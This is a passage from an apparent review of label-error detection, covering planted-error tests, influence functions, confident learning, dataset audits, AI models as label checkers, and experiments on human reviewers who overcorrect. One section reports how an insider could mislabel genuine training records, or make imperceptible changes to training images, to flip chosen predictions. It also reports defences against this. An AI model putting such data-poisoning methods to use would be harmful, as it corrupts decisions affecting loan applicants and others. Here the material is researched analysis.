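The simulated reviewer compares each label with the original and always makes the right choice. Pruthi and colleagues state that they "assume that a human would inspect the list and identify mislabelling". The test therefore measures only the ranking. It penalises time spent on correct instances but does not measure the damage a reviewer could do to them.

Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 5,000 of 50,000 small photographs, and their method placed more than 80% of these errors in the first 20% of its ranking. A reviewer who read that far would see 10,000 images, about 4,000 with wrong labels and 6,000 with correct ones. If the reviewer left 20% of the wrong labels as they were (undercorrection) and changed 5% of the correct ones (overcorrection), they would fix 3,200 labels and make 300 correct ones wrong, so the review would be well worth doing.

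Now suppose that only 1% of the labels were wrong and that the ranking was just as good. The same 10,000 images would contain 400 wrong labels and 9,600 correct ones. The same reviewer would repair 320 and spoil 480, leaving the dataset with more errors than before. In general, reviewing a set of flags reduces the number of wrong labels only if

precision × share of wrong labels repaired > (1 − precision) × share of correct labels changed

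For this reviewer, precision must be above about 6%. The error rates here are invented, and real ones depend on the people and the task. A reviewer who never overcorrects would need only a precision above zero. A planted-error test can't show how good a ranking needs to be for ordinary people to use it safely.

### Planted errors in flip sets

Yang and colleagues also planted errors to test whether the instances in their relabelling sets were mislabelled. In one demonstration, they flipped 1,000 of 9,632 labels in the hate-speech data. The resulting model classified the harmless sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hateful. The search returned a single training post, "TRUTH NO LIE.", which the researchers had mislabelled as hate. Correcting that label before training would reverse the prediction.

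This example shows how the method should work in a dispute, but it was hand-picked. For a fuller test, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in three datasets and looked only at test cases that the model then got wrong. The table shows the average number of planted errors in a flip set, followed by the average number of normal points (those with unflipped labels). The percentages are the planted errors' share of the flip set, calculated from these averages.

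| Search | Loans | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 11.6 and 22.9 (34%) | 0.8 and 1.3 (38%) | 55.8 and 8.2 (87%) |
| Removal, simple search | 47.9 and 30.6 (61%) | 1.8 and 2.1 (46%) | 146.8 and 31.9 (82%) |
| Removal, iterative search | 45.6 and 27.0 (63%) | 1.8 and 2.1 (46%) | 104.2 and 21.0 (83%) |

A random draw from the training data would contain 30% planted errors, and for loans the share in the relabelling sets is barely higher. Someone who relabelled a whole set would correct about 12 labels and make about 23 correct ones wrong. For loans and film reviews, a reviewer would find more errors per record read in a removal set than in a relabelling set, although relabelling sets are smaller and so leave less to investigate, as Yang and colleagues emphasize.

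The formulas suggest why. A removal search tends to pick labels that conflict with the model's predictions, because removing those has the largest estimated effect. A relabelling search gives such labels no extra weight and selects instances whose features give them leverage over the disputed case.

The much higher figure for hate speech, 87%, should probably not be compared with 30%, because only 11% of the posts were hateful to begin with. After the researchers flipped 30% of all labels, about 8% of the posts were hateful and labelled "hate", while about 27% were harmless but labelled "hate". Planted errors therefore made up about 78% of the posts with that label. To correct the prediction for a harmless post that the model had classified as hateful, the search would draw mainly on these posts. If most of the misclassified posts were harmless, which seems likely with so many false "hate"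 labels, 87% is only a modest improvement on chance.

The searches also return sets when nobody has planted errors. On the original film reviews, for example, relabelling sets averaged 138.5 reviews. The original data may contain some natural errors, but finding such a set is not evidence of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested a systematic error. They gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest "tag Y", then relabelled 90% of the creditworthy tag X applicants as defaulters. These false records made up about 18% of the training data, but 60% of the average flip set for misclassified tag X applicants and 23% for misclassified tag Y applicants. In this case the search did point to the source of the problem, because a reviewer who noticed many defaulters from one group in a flip set would have reason to check how that group was labelled, even if they couldn't tell that any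 single record was false.

### From digits to chest X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues also looked at single wrong predictions, and the results differed greatly between two kinds of image. In the digit data with the relabelled 9s, they took one misclassified digit and found the ten training images that contributed most to the error. All ten were planted errors, which chance can't explain, since planted errors made up only about 10% of the training images.

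They then trained a larger network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. Because only positive labels were changed, planted errors made up less than 20% of the whole dataset, about 10% if the classes were equal in size. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training scans were planted errors. The researchers consider this better than chance, using 20% as the baseline. Ten scans drawn at random would include three or more planted errors about 32% of the time if the share were 20%, and about 7% of the time if it were 10%. A single example with three hits is weak evidence either way, though planted errors did tend to have higher influence scores across the dataset.

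Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structures in the scans, and that their estimate may have been too crude because it used only the network's last layer. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts. A reviewer with this list would have had to clear seven scans that had no planted errors, several of them unusual enough to look suspicious. Reading a chest X-ray also takes a radiologist, whereas digits are easy to check by eye.

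### Why rare examples look like mistakes

Feldman's theory explains why correct but unusual examples keep turning up among the flags. A category such as "bird" contains many subgroups: different species, seen from different angles, in the open or among leaves. A few are common and a great many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A training set will contain just one example of some subgroups. If the model can't work out that example's label from the others, it can only memorize it. Feldman measures memorization as a difference between two probabilities:

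memorization of instance i = P(the model gives i its recorded label after training with i) − P(the same after training without i)

A correct label on a one-of-a-kind bird and a wrong label on an ordinary one both get high values, because nothing else in the data supports either label. Self-influence measures nearly the same thing. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, concludes that this measure cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from rare and useful ones.

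Memorizing a one-off training example is useless if the model will never be given a similar case. If the example comes from a subgroup that makes up roughly one in n of all cases, where n is the size of the training set, memorizing it probably improves accuracy for the whole subgroup. Feldman's central point is that a single example isn't enough to distinguish these two situations, so a learning algorithm has to memorize the useless examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

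He proves that the expected error rate is at least the best achievable rate plus a fixed amount for every one-off example that the model fails to fit. His illustration has 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. With ten classes, the best achievable rate is about 15%.

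The illustration assumes that all the labels are correct. Feldman shows that when some are wrong, memorizing a one-off example still helps as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, but it helps less as the gap between those probabilities narrows. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorizing can harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the formal results apply to typical datasets.

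Experiments support the main idea. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated which training images neural networks memorize and which test images those training images affect. Besides outliers and mislabelled images, the networks had memorized images that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang conclude that limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for an under-represented subgroup than for others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

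A label that the rest of the data does not support is therefore a reason for a reviewer to look at an instance, but a poor reason to delete it. *SoK* points to a second number that could help, which is the instance's influence on the correct prediction of each test case. A rare and useful example has a strong influence on at least one test case, while a useless example has none. This only works if the test data contains the rare subgroup. Wrongly relabelling a rare example may also do more harm than deleting it, because the model may memorize the wrong label and apply it to every similar case, whereas without the example its predictions for the subgroup will sometimes be right.

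### What automatic cleaning removes

Some cleaning methods use no human reviewer. *Step-E* (2025), for example, permanently drops persistent outliers during training, up to a preset limit. Planted-error tests are informative about such methods because no reviewer restores the correct instances that the algorithm removes.

When errors are rare, cleaning can remove many correct examples along with them. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 5% of 50,000 small photographs, mostly by changing the label. Their cleaning method scores each image on its neighbours' labels, its distance from similar images and its difficulty for the model, then sorts the images into groups by risk and removes the riskier ones. With two groups, it removed 98% of the corrupted images but also about 4,900 good ones, so only a third of the images it removed were corrupted.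 With four groups, it removed nearly all the corrupted images and about 15,600 good ones, a third of all the good images.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the correct images removed by mistake were hard ones, meaning those among the 20% of their class that were most difficult for the model to learn. Hard images made up 53% of these removals when 5% of the data was corrupted and 74% when 10% was. Their share fell to 12% at a corruption rate of 20%, and almost to zero at 40%. So hard but correct images were most over-represented at the low error rates one would hope to find in a decent dataset.

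The shares depend heavily on how "difficult" is defined. At 5% corruption, counting the most difficult 10% gives a share of 18%, and counting the most difficult 30% gives 81%. The measure is also partly circular, as the authors acknowledge, because the cleaning method itself uses difficulty to decide what to remove. Difficulty is also not the same as belonging to a small social group. The experiment lends some support to Feldman's concern, but it used photographs of animals and vehicles, so it doesn't show what cleaning would do to, say, loan applicants from a minority.

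The same paper gives a reason to distrust claims that one cleaning method is more careful than another, because a method can spare more good images simply by removing fewer images overall. At 5% corruption, the versions with three and four groups had precision of 15% and 14%, against 33% for the version with two. When Chen and colleagues made all three remove the same number of images, the differences almost disappeared.

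Losing some good data might be acceptable if cleaning made models much better, but *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports no such gain on real labels. The researchers trained models on 870,514 apps to predict which ones the store would remove. Three detectors all flagged the same 7,598 apps, less than 1% of the total. Removing those apps from the training data lowered the AUC by 0.0003. No version of the cleaning raised it, and relabelling the apps instead made no real difference. The paper notes that so few apps could hardly affect an average over 261,155 test cases, that larger removals discarded useful information, and that the test labels also contained errors, which hides some of the benefit. Corrections may still matter to developers whose apps resemble the flagged ones, even though they would barely change an overall accuracy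 figure.

Removing influential records can also be the wrong fix when a model's errors come from missing records. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deliberately left out 20 of the children who hadn't returned, so three of the remaining four were children who had. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. For one of those predictions, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any of the other roughly 20,000 patients.

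All four records were correct. The records of the three children who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error, so a reviewer looking for harmful data might have deleted them, leaving the model with a single child to learn from. The proper remedy was to find the records of the 20 missing children, but an algorithm cannot flag records that are not in the data.

### Changing true labels on purpose

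A search for a flip set doesn't depend on whether the original decision was right. In the retraining tests by Yang and colleagues, the hate-speech model was correct on 87% of test posts, and relabelling flipped its prediction for 87% of all test posts. Only 13% of the original predictions were wrong, so at least 74 of every 87 flips made a correct prediction wrong.

Yang and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by deliberately mislabelling genuine training data and retraining the model to reverse a just decision. A lender's employee could use the search to find which labels to change, get a friend's refused loan approved or an approved loan refused, and describe the changes as corrections. They recommend regular checks of the data, strict control over who can alter it, and training methods that a few bad labels can't easily sway. But reviewers need permission to change labels,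 so access control alone can't rule out abuse by one of them.

An attacker may not need to change any labels. Koh and Liang used influence functions to make tiny changes to training photographs for a model that distinguished dogs from fish. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals and kept their true labels, so a reviewer who compared them with their labels would have found nothing to correct. Koh and Liang targeted each test prediction separately. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse 57% of the 591 predictions that had been correct. Changing two reversed 77%, and changing ten reversed all but one.

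## Audits of real datasets: how often a flagged label is wrong

When researchers plant errors in a dataset, they know which labels are wrong. In a real dataset, people have to judge each flagged label, so an audit tests their judgment as well as the algorithm. Several of the largest audits used confident learning to flag labels.

### How confident learning works

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes the method and uses it to audit ten well-known datasets. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose an archive has 100 documents labelled "letter" and 100 labelled "memo".

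1. The auditor splits the documents into parts, trains a model on all the parts but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every document a set of predicted probabilities from a model that was not trained on it.
2. Each label gets its own threshold, which is the average probability of that label among the documents that carry it. Say this is 0.80 for "memo" and 0.70 for "letter". Separate thresholds allow for the model being less sure about some labels than others.
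3. The algorithm counts the documents that reach a threshold. A document labelled "letter" with a memo probability of 0.85 counts as a likely memo. One with probabilities of 0.60 for "memo" and 0.40 for "letter" reaches neither threshold and doesn't count. Suppose that 60 of the documents labelled "letter" count as letters and 15 as memos, while 76 of those labelled "memo" count as memos and 4 as letters.
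4. The algorithm scales these counts up to the whole archive. Of the 75 counted documents labelled "letter", 15 look like memos, which is 20%, or 20 of the 100. For "memo" it is 4 of 80, or 5 of the 100. The estimate is therefore 25 wrong labels in 200.
5. The algorithm flags 25 documents, choosing those with the lowest margin:

margin = probability of the recorded label − probability of the likeliest other label

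Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong before anyone reviews them, then flags that many. It assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an item's true category. Northcutt and colleagues think this is reasonable because, for example, people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. But the assumption also implies that a blurred photograph of a tiger is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

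### The 2021 audit of ten benchmarks

The ten datasets are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare models. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the item beside typical examples of the recorded label and the label the model predicted, and could choose either, both or neither. A flag counted as confirmed unless at least three of the five chose the recorded label. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the two datasets with the most flags, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

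| Dataset | Contents | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
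| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news | Posts to discussion groups | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but few datasets were close to that average. MNIST's low figure is unsurprising because confirmed errors make up only 0.15% of its test images. But error rates don't fully explain the differences between datasets. Confirmed errors were about as common in Caltech-256 (1.5%) as in AudioSet (1.4%), yet a flag in AudioSet was more than four times as likely to be right.

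The voting rule also made it fairly easy to confirm a flag. Of the 2,916 confirmed flags in ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the model's label for 1,428 and "neither" for 293. For another 597, a majority thought both labels fitted, so the recorded label was incomplete rather than wrong. No answer had a majority for the remaining 598. Counting only the first two groups, a total of 1,721 images, would lower the share of flags confirmed from 54% to 32%.

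Some of the flags that the workers rejected were on correctly labelled but unusual pictures. One photograph of an aeroplane shows the runway from inside the cockpit. Another shows only part of an antique sewing machine, and a third shows a drinking straw used as a pole in a model village. Feldman's theory predicts that correct but rare examples like these will be among those flagged. Automatic cleaning would have removed them.

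The workers also made mistakes. For example, they got the answer wrong for a photograph of a camel spider labelled "tick". The algorithm correctly flagged the label, but the model's alternative, "scorpion", was also wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues checked the workers' reliability by asking experts to review 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images, and the workers had found errors in 42%. However, the experts chose the model's label for only 18% of the images, compared with the workers' 25%, and answered "neither" more often. The experts may have known of a better label, but seeing the model's suggestion may also have swayed the workers.

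The experts also found errors in 16% of the unflagged images. Unflagged images make up 89% of ImageNet, so most of its errors were among them. Northcutt and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of the unflagged errors, both labels fitted the image.

### Later audits

Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) had less success with confident learning when they built *Wake Vision*, a collection of photographs for training very small devices to detect whether a person is in view. They inspected the flagged labels and found that 81 of 632 (13%) were wrong in the validation set and 267 of 1,672 (16%) were wrong in the test set. They concluded that the method took too much human work to use on their training sets, the larger of which has almost 6 million images.

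That conclusion may have been too pessimistic. The validation and test labels came from boxes that people had drawn or verified around objects. The larger training set used rougher labels, about 15% of which were wrong, so a higher proportion of the labels flagged there would probably have been real errors. For the validation and test sets, Banbury and colleagues paid three people to label each of about 71,000 images, which cost roughly $7,000. They estimate that doing the same for 6 million images would cost $600,000.

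Northcutt and colleagues could not measure recall directly because their reviewers checked only flagged items and, for ImageNet, a sample of the unflagged ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes a check of all 400,000 labels in that document collection, which allows recall to be measured directly. Seven student volunteers checked the labels over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they marked as wrong or uncertain.

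The researchers then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents with each of 11 models. According to the human review, 11.8% of these documents had a wrong or doubtful label. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, and the flags caught only 11% to 23% of all such labels. Confident learning also put the error rate far too low, at 2% to 6%. Checking a random sample gives a better estimate. An earlier review of 16,000 randomly chosen training documents had come within one percentage point of the full review's result.

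About 31% of the test documents labelled "letter" had a wrong or doubtful label, and the flags caught an eighth of those. When the reviewers could give a new label to a document wrongly labelled "letter", they chose "memo" 84% of the time. The models had learned to label memos as letters from thousands of examples, which explains why the flags missed so many of these errors.

A more extreme example is a placeholder page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The test set contains 54 such pages, 43 of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages. An algorithm that flags disagreements between labels and predictions would therefore not flag the 43, though a person would see at once that they are not advertisements.

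Precision also depends on how far down a ranking the reviewer reads. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, a paper on handwritten Arabic-script text, reports that up to 90% of the 50 highest-ranked samples in a dataset contained errors. This result supports reviewing those 50 samples but is a poor guide to the error rate further down the ranking.

### Calculating how many errors the flags miss

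Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires people to check the flags. If the base rate is also known, say from a random sample, recall can be calculated. The part of the dataset that is both flagged and wrong equals the share flagged multiplied by precision. It also equals the base rate multiplied by recall. Therefore

precision = base rate × recall / share flagged

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines how researchers build difficult benchmarks by keeping the images that existing models get wrong. A model also counts as wrong when its answer is right but the label is mistaken, so this practice collects label errors along with hard images. Guo points out that a strict version of this screen works much like a label-error detector.

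ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and people have relabelled all of it twice. All 66 of the classifiers in Guo's main test missed the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. According to the more recent relabeling, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Putting these figures into the formula gives

0.61 = 0.111 × recall / 0.038, so recall = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

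These flags would have caught about 21% of the wrong labels. If a reviewer had corrected all of these without changing any correct labels, the dataset's error rate would have fallen only from 11.1% to 8.8%.

Flagging more images catches more errors, but precision falls. The table shows this for three of Guo's screens, with recall calculated from the formula.

| Which images are flagged | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
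|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by one standard classifier | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| Missed by all four models in a published screen | 10.8% | 41% | 40% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

With the first screen, a reviewer would have to look at about 12,500 images and would still miss more than a third of the errors. In ImageNet, about 9% of the labels that the strictest screen did not flag were wrong, so the absence of a flag does not show that a label is correct.

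A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help find wrong labels. In the RVL-CDIP audit, the most accurate of the 11 models had the lowest recall, 10.5%. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected, and the network that best predicted the original, wrong labels ranked 29th at predicting the corrected ones. Powerful models may learn the annotators' consistent mistakes. But image selection may explain part of the ImageNet result, because the set contains only images on which one mid-sized network had disagreed with the label.

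Some errors are omissions, so there is no label to flag. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) looked for pedestrians that annotators had overlooked or outlined badly in KITTI, a collection of street photographs used in research on self-driving cars. They had people search the photographs afresh and found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. They also tested algorithms that propose places where a pedestrian seems to be missing, and even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. The researchers compared quick and thorough ways of checking the proposals, and found that low-quality checking can introduce more errors than it removes.

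### Preference data and a working labelling operation

The audits above flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead flagged labels by their estimated effect on a model's performance. Their dataset records which of two chatbot replies a person found more helpful. Developers use such data to train a reward model, which scores replies. Min and colleagues suspected that some annotators had favoured the longer reply. They collected comparisons in which the better reply was short, estimated how much each training label worsened the reward model's performance on those comparisons, and flagged the 100 most harmful labels.

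People then judged the flagged labels and 100 randomly chosen ones.

| Labels | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged labels were more than three times as likely to be wrong, which is good evidence that influence can guide a search for errors in real data. But more than half of them were correct or ties. "Mislabelled" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for digits or documents, because it means that the new annotators preferred the other reply, and reasonable people can differ about which reply is more helpful.

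*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a flagging system in use at Uber AI Solutions, which produces training data for language models. Annotators there follow detailed written rules. When they compose a conversation, for example, the rules may require a certain length for each message, a greeting in the first message, and a professional tone. AI models and simple programs check the work against each rule in about two seconds and flag possible violations, which the annotator can fix or dismiss.

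Over a month, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false alarms, but an annotator's response doesn't prove that a flag was right or wrong. An annotator may change a sentence because that is quicker than disputing the flag, or may dismiss a valid flag. Malreddy and colleagues also mention that annotators were gaining experience and the interface was improving during the month.

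The system's results on test conversations are another reason for caution. The researchers had inserted the violations in these conversations, so they knew which flags were right, and overall precision was between 62% and 67%. Precision was 100% for formatting rules and 91% for simple rules about wording, but 40% for subjective rules such as tone. If the flags in the working operation were 65% precise, annotators would have changed work that already met the rules in response to at least 17 of every 100 flags. Precision there may have been higher, for example if most of the flags concerned formatting, but this can't be determined from the acceptance rate alone.

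### When the checkers disagree

Every precision figure in these audits treats somebody's judgement as the truth, so it depends on whose judgement is used. Guo found that the two relabelings of ImageNet agree for 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. In the first, ReaL, raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. In the second, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object and labelled it from scratch.

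ReImageNet and ReaL agree less than it may seem, because both accept most of the original labels. ReImageNet rejects 11.1% of them and ReaL rejects 15.7%, and two checkers who rejected labels at random at those rates would agree on about 77% of the images. The figures imply that both relabelings reject only about 6% of the labels and disagree about another 14%. A reviewer who followed one standard would therefore often change labels that are correct under the other.

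The measured accuracy of the flags depends on which relabeling is used to check them. Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% have a wrong label according to ReImageNet and 69% according to ReaL. It also depends on how an audit treats pictures with several objects. Guo counted a label as correct if its object appears anywhere in the picture, which covers about 30% of the images in the set. Northcutt and colleagues counted an image as an error if most workers thought two labels fitted. Such differences are one reason estimates of ImageNet's error rate range from 6% to nearly 20%.

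Sometimes the correct label is unsettled because the question allows several answers. VQA v2 contains questions about pictures, each answered by ten people, and the most common answer serves as the official one. For 19% of the questions in Guo's sample, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. In RVL-CDIP, about half of the documents with wrong labels fit none of the collection's 16 categories, so a reviewer who can only choose another category cannot correct them.

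Even translating sentences into formal logic leaves room for interpretation. "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one, and the two readings need different formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked entries from two collections of sentences paired with formulas. They found more than one defensible reading for 18% of the 275 FOLIO entries and 51% of the 100 MALLS entries.

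The same audit found wrong formulas in about 42% of the entries in each collection. FOLIO's rate is high partly because some of its entries are stories of about six sentences, and the researchers counted a whole entry as wrong if it had one bad formula. Two reviewers trained in mathematics and logic checked the entries. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed on 9% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries about whether the original formula was right.

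### AI models as checkers

If checking flags takes too many people, AI models might do some of it. Guo tested two recent models that can interpret images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. The table compares the models' results, and those of ReaL's human raters on the same images, with ReImageNet.

| Images | AI models: precision | AI models: recall | ReaL raters: precision | ReaL raters: recall |
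|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 68% | 47% | 36% | 56% |
| Missed by eight classifiers | 83% | 66% | 69% | 82% |
| Missed by one model in all of 324 crops | 90% | 72% | 66% | 81% |

The AI models raised fewer false alarms than the human raters but missed more errors, so they were not clearly worse than people when judged against ReImageNet. ReImageNet is itself a human judgement and may be mistaken, but it was the standard for both groups.

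The AI models did much worse on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photographs that had fooled an earlier classifier. One person labelled 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, and reached a decision on 140. Fourteen had a wrong label, and the AI models together caught only one of these errors. The sample is small, and the annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a separate check. But the result shows that a checker's record on one set of images can be a poor guide to its performance on another. ImageNet-A's makers had already selected clear pictures of single objects, so the remaining errors may have been unusually hard to spot.

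Using AI checkers to estimate an error rate is therefore risky. In a larger sample from ImageNet-A, the two models rejected 4% of the labels, while the human annotator rejected 10%. On part of another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, the models rejected 17%, while the true figure according to ReImageNet was 32%. Guo recommends calibrating AI checkers on the kind of images they will check.

Brunello and colleagues report more encouraging results for two collections of logic formulas, FOLIO and MALLS. They asked AI models to judge each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and to write a replacement for any they didn't judge right. The best of the three models, Google's Gemma 4, rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. In both collections, more than 97% of the formulas it accepted were right. The researchers then simulated a human reviewer who checked the uncertain cases first, then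 those judged wrong, and corrected every error. The reviewer needed to check 20% of the entries to make 90% of FOLIO correct, and 5% to do the same for MALLS. Checking entries in random order would have required reviewing 76%.

Some of the savings come from replacements that the AI model wrote and nobody checked, not just from pointing the reviewer to the right entries. In MALLS, 58% of the formulas were correct at the start, so a person who corrected 5% of the entries could raise that to 63% at most. Unchecked replacements must account for the remaining 27 percentage points of the improvement, and for at least 12 points in FOLIO.

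Replacing labels without review works well when many of them are wrong and the model is good at the task, but it is riskier in a clean dataset. Brunello and colleagues also ran the procedure on 213 formulas that instructors had already verified, and the AI models replaced up to 5% of them with wrong ones. If only 1% of a dataset's labels were wrong, replacing labels with that failure rate would add more errors than it could remove.

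## Controlled experiments on people who check machine-made labels

Most dataset audits treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so they cannot measure how often reviewers are wrong. Experimenters can measure this by having people check labels that the experimenters already know to be right or wrong. They then calculate overcorrection (the share of right labels that a reviewer changes) and undercorrection (the share of wrong labels that a reviewer leaves unchanged).

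### When review makes labels better

Suppose that a share *a* of the labels is right before review. If only two labels are possible, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", changing a wrong label always makes it right. After review, therefore,

share right = a × (1 − overcorrection) + (1 − a) × (1 − undercorrection)

The table gives the result for a reviewer who misses half of the wrong labels.

| Right before review | Overcorrection | Right after review |
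|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 70% |

When 90% of the labels are right, this reviewer does more harm than good if overcorrection exceeds about 5.6%. When half are right, the limit is 50%.

For a set of flagged labels, 1 − a is the precision of the flags, so when the flags are more precise, a reviewer can overcorrect more and still improve the labels. For example, if 900 of 1,000 labels are right, a reviewer with 10% overcorrection and 50% undercorrection who reads them all will repair 50 and spoil 90, leaving 860 right. If an algorithm instead flags 100 of those labels, half of them wrong, and the reviewer reads only those with the same error rates, they will repair 25 and spoil 5, leaving 920 right.

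If there are more than two labels, the formula gives the best case, because a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another. It also treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed, although a reviewer who expects many errors may be quicker to change labels.

### Checking figures from company reports

The largest of these experiments measured both error rates. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The participant had to decide whether the figure shown above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct for one year and one category of emissions. The researchers had written the figures, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

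The researchers varied three things, giving eight conditions. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the figures for four of them were wrong. Someone who accepted every figure would have judged 43% correctly, and someone who rejected every figure would have judged 57% correctly. Participants judged 68% correctly if they had to supply the right figure and 66% if they didn't.

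Requiring people to correct the figures they rejected made them reject fewer, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The two-point difference in accuracy was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028) but disappeared in a regression that accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors and suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones. They did not test this, and their results are a reason for caution, because participants who only had to judge rejected more correct figures. The people making corrections would have to notice and undo those mistakes.

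A requirement that makes people slower to object might also help more in a cleaner dataset than it did here, because when nine labels in ten are right, overcorrection causes most of the harm.

What participants had to know made a much larger difference than any of the three conditions.

- They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category.
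- They caught 31% of errors that could be recognised only by applying the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company.

One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones.

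About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Most of the figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who readily rejected them. Sceptics might have no advantage, or even do worse, when nearly all the suggestions are right. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a clear effect. The bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of better pay.

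The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so it can't show whether people would have done better on their own.

### Suggestions on subjective questions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to read quotes from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 in New York, and to choose the themes that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as a list under the quote or already highlighted among the answers. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

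Suggestions didn't save time. On the New York quotes, unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds and those who saw suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds, although some of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested their understanding.

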